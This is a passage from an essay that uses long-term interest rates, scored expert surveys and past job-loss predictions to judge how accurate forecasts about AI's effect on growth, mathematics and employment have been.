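Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money if they are wrong. Asked in another Clark Center poll whether AI would substantially raise income growth, Pete Klenow of Stanford replied, "The stock market seems to think so." But share prices are a poor guide to economic growth, because they can rise when a few companies expect large profits, even if the economy grows no faster than before. Long-term interest rates should be a better guide to the economy as a whole.

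People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and both push interest rates up. Economists often express this with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent and θ is 1, growth of 1.5 percent implies an interest rate of 2.5 percent. Growth of 5.7 percent, enough to match Britain's acceleration, implies 6.7 percent, and explosive growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. No rich country's government has to pay close to 31 percent above inflation to borrow for thirty years, so investors evidently don't assume that explosive growth will happen.

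A small chance of explosive growth would raise long-term interest rates only slightly. At 2.5 percent interest, a bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years costs about $48 today. If explosive growth begins in ten years, people will be around 190 times richer by the time the bond pays out, and another $100 will mean almost nothing to them. Someone who gives that future a 10 percent chance should pay about 10 percent less for the bond, or $43, which raises the interest rate from 2.5 to 2.9 percent. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a rise that small. A 50 percent chance of explosive growth would raise the rate to 4.9 percent, which would be much harder to miss.

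The formula also assumes that growth reaches the people who save. If AI's gains went mostly to a few owners, everyone else would have no reason to save less. Stock made a similar distinction in the poll that Klenow answered. Stock's answer referred to national income, which includes corporate profits, and he was less sure that personal income would rise at all. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might even save more, which would push interest rates down just before growth accelerated.

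Investors may not have thought about explosive growth from AI. A trader who is sure it will arrive in fifteen years can bet on higher interest rates, but the bet pays off only when other investors come to agree, and the trader may run out of money or clients first. Low interest rates are therefore reasonable evidence that few investors with much money at stake are confident of explosive growth soon. They are weak evidence against a 10 percent chance of it, and even weaker evidence against a slower transformation that changes people's work without making most of them much richer.

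## How earlier forecasts turned out

It is too early to judge forecasts for 2050, but the outcomes of some shorter-term forecasts by the same researchers and panels are already known. Most experts underestimated AI's capabilities, especially in mathematics, and many expected too much job loss too soon. There are too many exceptions to conclude that AI capabilities generally arrive sooner than experts expect and job losses later.

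### Mathematics, twenty-four years early

In AI Impacts' October 2023 survey, which also asked about jobs, AI researchers gave AI an even chance of producing theorems fit for a top journal by 2045, and of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one.

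AI did both in 2026. In August, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new result about prime numbers and written it up as a paper. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this a major advance but said that the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem about primes, was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gave a proof that a smooth fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which means the equations for fluid motion can break down.

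Then, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself that he had found with Claude's help. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof.

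*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 377 results in October besides those on the two Millennium problems, most of them from a single prompt.

A date with an even chance is not a promise, so a miss of 24 years doesn't by itself show how bad the forecast was. What matters is how likely the researchers thought an early solution was. If the chance is the same every year, even odds over 27 years imply a chance of

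1 − 2^(−3/27) ≈ 7 percent

for the first three. Events with a 7 percent chance do happen. It is harder to excuse AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median date had moved *later*, to about 2054. AI needed another 21 months, to which those researchers would have given about 4 percent on the same assumption.

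People much closer to the event also failed to predict it. Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI system working alone would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035. The journal requirement explains some of that delay, but hardly nine years. OpenAI set its new model to work on all six open problems a week before the announcement. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

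### How LEAP's question could still resolve "No"

LEAP asked its panel about the Millennium problems in August and September 2025, a year before AI first solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, a 20 percent chance by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2040 figure at about 30 percent or lower, and another quarter at about 81 percent or higher.

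Experts with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also thought that the remaining ones needed conceptual breakthroughs beyond the current kind of AI. One specialist wrote that this kind of AI could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". Another expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians might solve one within a year and a half. AI at a different company solved one, Navier–Stokes, 20 months after he said this.

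The optimists were right about the mathematics, but the question may still resolve against them. Under Murphy and colleagues' rule for LEAP, it resolves "Yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution. As of November 25, the institute had not recognized the Riemann proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). The institute must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and the only prize so far took more than seven. LEAP requires only a report, so a "Yes" for 2027 remains possible. Some panelists gave low chances for 2027 and 2030 precisely because they expected this delay. Those forecasts were partly about how fast the institute works, so they are weaker evidence that the panelists misjudged AI. The delay can't excuse a low forecast for 2040, since the institute has fourteen years to report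 a solution.

Five mathematicians must also judge whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without AI. This should be easy for Navier–Stokes, because up to 10,000 AI agents at a time worked on the problem for about 88 hours. The Riemann proof is less clear-cut. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes Alpöge guiding the search and Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge published no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The judges would therefore have to rely heavily on his account of who did what.

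### Forecasts for the year ahead

Over a single year, forecasters do much better. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking readers to predict where things would stand a year later. Epoch AI scored the 421 sets of answers:

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
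| Fixing real software bugs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

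On the five tests, two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. That record is respectable and not consistently cautious. But the respondents were unusual, since half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and most had heard of the survey from an AI newsletter or on X. Even they predicted only about half of the revenue. Part of the reason is that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many multiplied the figure they were given by two or three, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

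Small errors in forecasting the pace of progress add up over longer periods. The one-year forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect. But in the summer of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to reach 75 percent on the same test by the end of 2030, and Todd, a member of the panel, reports that it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Todd explains that he made his own misses because he often forecast a pace halfway between the old rate of improvement and the faster rate seen since 2024, and the faster rate continued.

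LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizons were out of date before the survey closed. The panel forecast how long a task AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, three days before the survey closed.

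The same experts gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. This measure will pass eight hours in early 2027 if it doubles every seven months, which is the slower of METR's estimates of how fast its 50 percent horizon doubles.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier paper in which experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

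### What a few scores can show

Researchers usually grade probabilities with the *Brier score*. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The AI Digest survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65 percent for acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the median forecasts score

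((0.60 − 1)² + (0.30 − 1)² + (0.65 − 1)²) ÷ 3 = (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. This sounds damning, but it shows almost nothing. If the three probabilities had been exactly right and the events independent, all three would still have happened about 12 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65), and the ideal forecaster would have received the same poor score.

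Distinguishing forecasters' errors from bad luck would take many more questions. If events that a forecaster rates at 70 percent happen 60 percent of the time, the error stands out clearly from chance only after roughly 90 independent questions. Questions about AI are far from independent. The same burst of progress led to higher FrontierMath scores, solutions to the Millennium problems and longer METR time horizons, so missing all three is closer to one mistake than three.

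The rules for settling a question can affect a forecast's score more than the forecast itself. If the Clay Institute reports an AI solution by the end of 2027, LEAP's 10 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor. If the report comes a month later, the same forecast gets 0.01, which is almost perfect, even though the proofs are the same.

The biggest problem with using earlier results to judge a forecast about 2050 is that people with opposite views of the future can agree about next year. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that a person may expect test scores to rise quickly and still think transformative AI is decades away, because they doubt that the tests measure what matters. More test results can't settle that disagreement.

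### The jobs that did not disappear

For its 2014 report *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, Pew Research Center asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". The experts split almost evenly, and 48 percent expected the machines to displace significant numbers of blue- and white-collar workers. Many in this group feared that masses of people would become effectively unemployable.

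That did not happen. American employers had about 139 million people on their payrolls in 2014 and nearly 160 million in 2025. The population grew too, but the share of people of prime working age with jobs also rose, from about 77 percent to more than 80. These totals don't show whether AI itself destroyed more jobs than it created, which was Pew's question, because the new jobs could have come from other parts of the economy. If so, the net loss from AI was small. Murphy and colleagues, citing several studies from 2025, describe AI's overall effect on employment as still small.

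The other 52 percent were right about jobs, but some of their expectations about the technology were wrong. As a group, they too expected robots and software to take over much of the work in many existing jobs by 2025. Todd estimates that only 5.7 percent of work tasks were even assisted by AI at the end of that year. Some, however, underestimated the technology. David Clark of MIT doubted that devices would be truly autonomous within twelve years, but by April 2025 Waymo was selling more than 250,000 rides a week in driverless cars. Clark was still right about the effect on work, since those rides were only about 0.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips.

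Pew's result can't be given a Brier score because the 48 percent is a share of people, not a probability. Pew also cautions that the experts volunteered and don't represent any larger group.

In the 2018 survey at three AI conferences, the median respondent expected AI to be capable of 40 percent of all paid tasks by 2023. This forecast is harder to check because nobody keeps a count of tasks. The exposure estimates used in growth models range from about 20 to 60 percent of the economy, but exposure is a much lower standard than being able to do a task alone, so the forecast was probably too early. It would have been badly wrong as a forecast of what firms would do, since AI assisted only about 4 percent of American work hours in late 2024.

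Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 percent was far too high as a forecast of the share of American jobs that would disappear within a decade of 2013. It can also be read as the share of jobs that computers would be able to do within "a decade or two", a period that ends in 2033.

A third reading treats their probabilities as a ranking, for which there is already some evidence to check. They gave waiters a 94 percent probability of being automatable and developers of software applications 4 percent. According to job counts that Murphy and colleagues collected, the number of waiters rose by 2.9 percent in the year to May 2024, while the number of software developers stayed about the same. One year is weak evidence, and restaurants were still recovering from the pandemic. But the ranking assumes that originality protects a job, which is hard to reconcile with AI that writes code and proves theorems.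 In the same counts, the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.6 percent, or about 133,000 jobs, which could be an early case of the displacement that Pew's pessimists had in mind.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Machines could not do this in 1985, and METR's results on tasks that need judgment show that they still can't, so he was at least four decades too early. Yet Simon did not expect mass unemployment. In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, he called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems.

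### Whether the pattern holds

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, wrote that AI becomes more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate skeptics predict. The record partly supports this, but Simon's forecast was about capability and was much too early, and the same is probably true of the 40 percent forecast. Simon was too early even about mathematics. In 1958, he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years.

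The leaders of AI companies have also tended to predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had reached a verdict on five prominent predictions by September. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of that year, and join the workforce as agents. The site picks the most publicized predictions, which are more likely than most to fail. Todd is less critical, and estimates that what the leaders promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

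AI companies' revenue has beaten nearly every forecast. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. This revenue is evidence of demand, but at only about 0.3 percent of American GDP, it doesn't show that AI has transformed the economy. Forecasters have also become better at predicting the short run. Most recent forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

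Dividing the forecasts by type of work fits the cases better. Forecasts have recently been too late for work that a computer can check, such as proofs and code, and too early for general work in ordinary settings, from reading scans to doing any job at all. Simon and the conference respondents are no longer exceptions under this division, because both were forecasting general work. The AI Digest's readers still are, because they expected too much progress on fixing software bugs, which a computer can check.

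The experts who predicted in the 2014 Pew survey that AI would displace workers were wrong largely because no machine of the following decade could do most people's jobs. Employers never had the option of using such a machine, so the failed forecasts are poor evidence of how slowly they would act if one existed. Anyone who cites the survey to show that AI will not displace workers is assuming that the machines of 2040 will be as limited as those of 2020.

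If forecasters expect machine intelligence too late but also underestimate how long it takes to change work, the two errors would partly offset each other in forecasts of an industrial-scale change in work. Suppose a forecaster expects high-level machine intelligence in 2047 and the change in work fifteen years later, in 2062. If the machines come ten years sooner but the delay is twice as long, the change arrives in 2067. A forecaster who corrected only the first date because of the Riemann proof would say 2052. Growth forecasts need even less correction. The economists' forecast of 3.5 percent growth already assumes rapid AI progress, so surprises in mathematics are a reason to consider that scenario more likely than 14 percent, but not to expect more growth from it.
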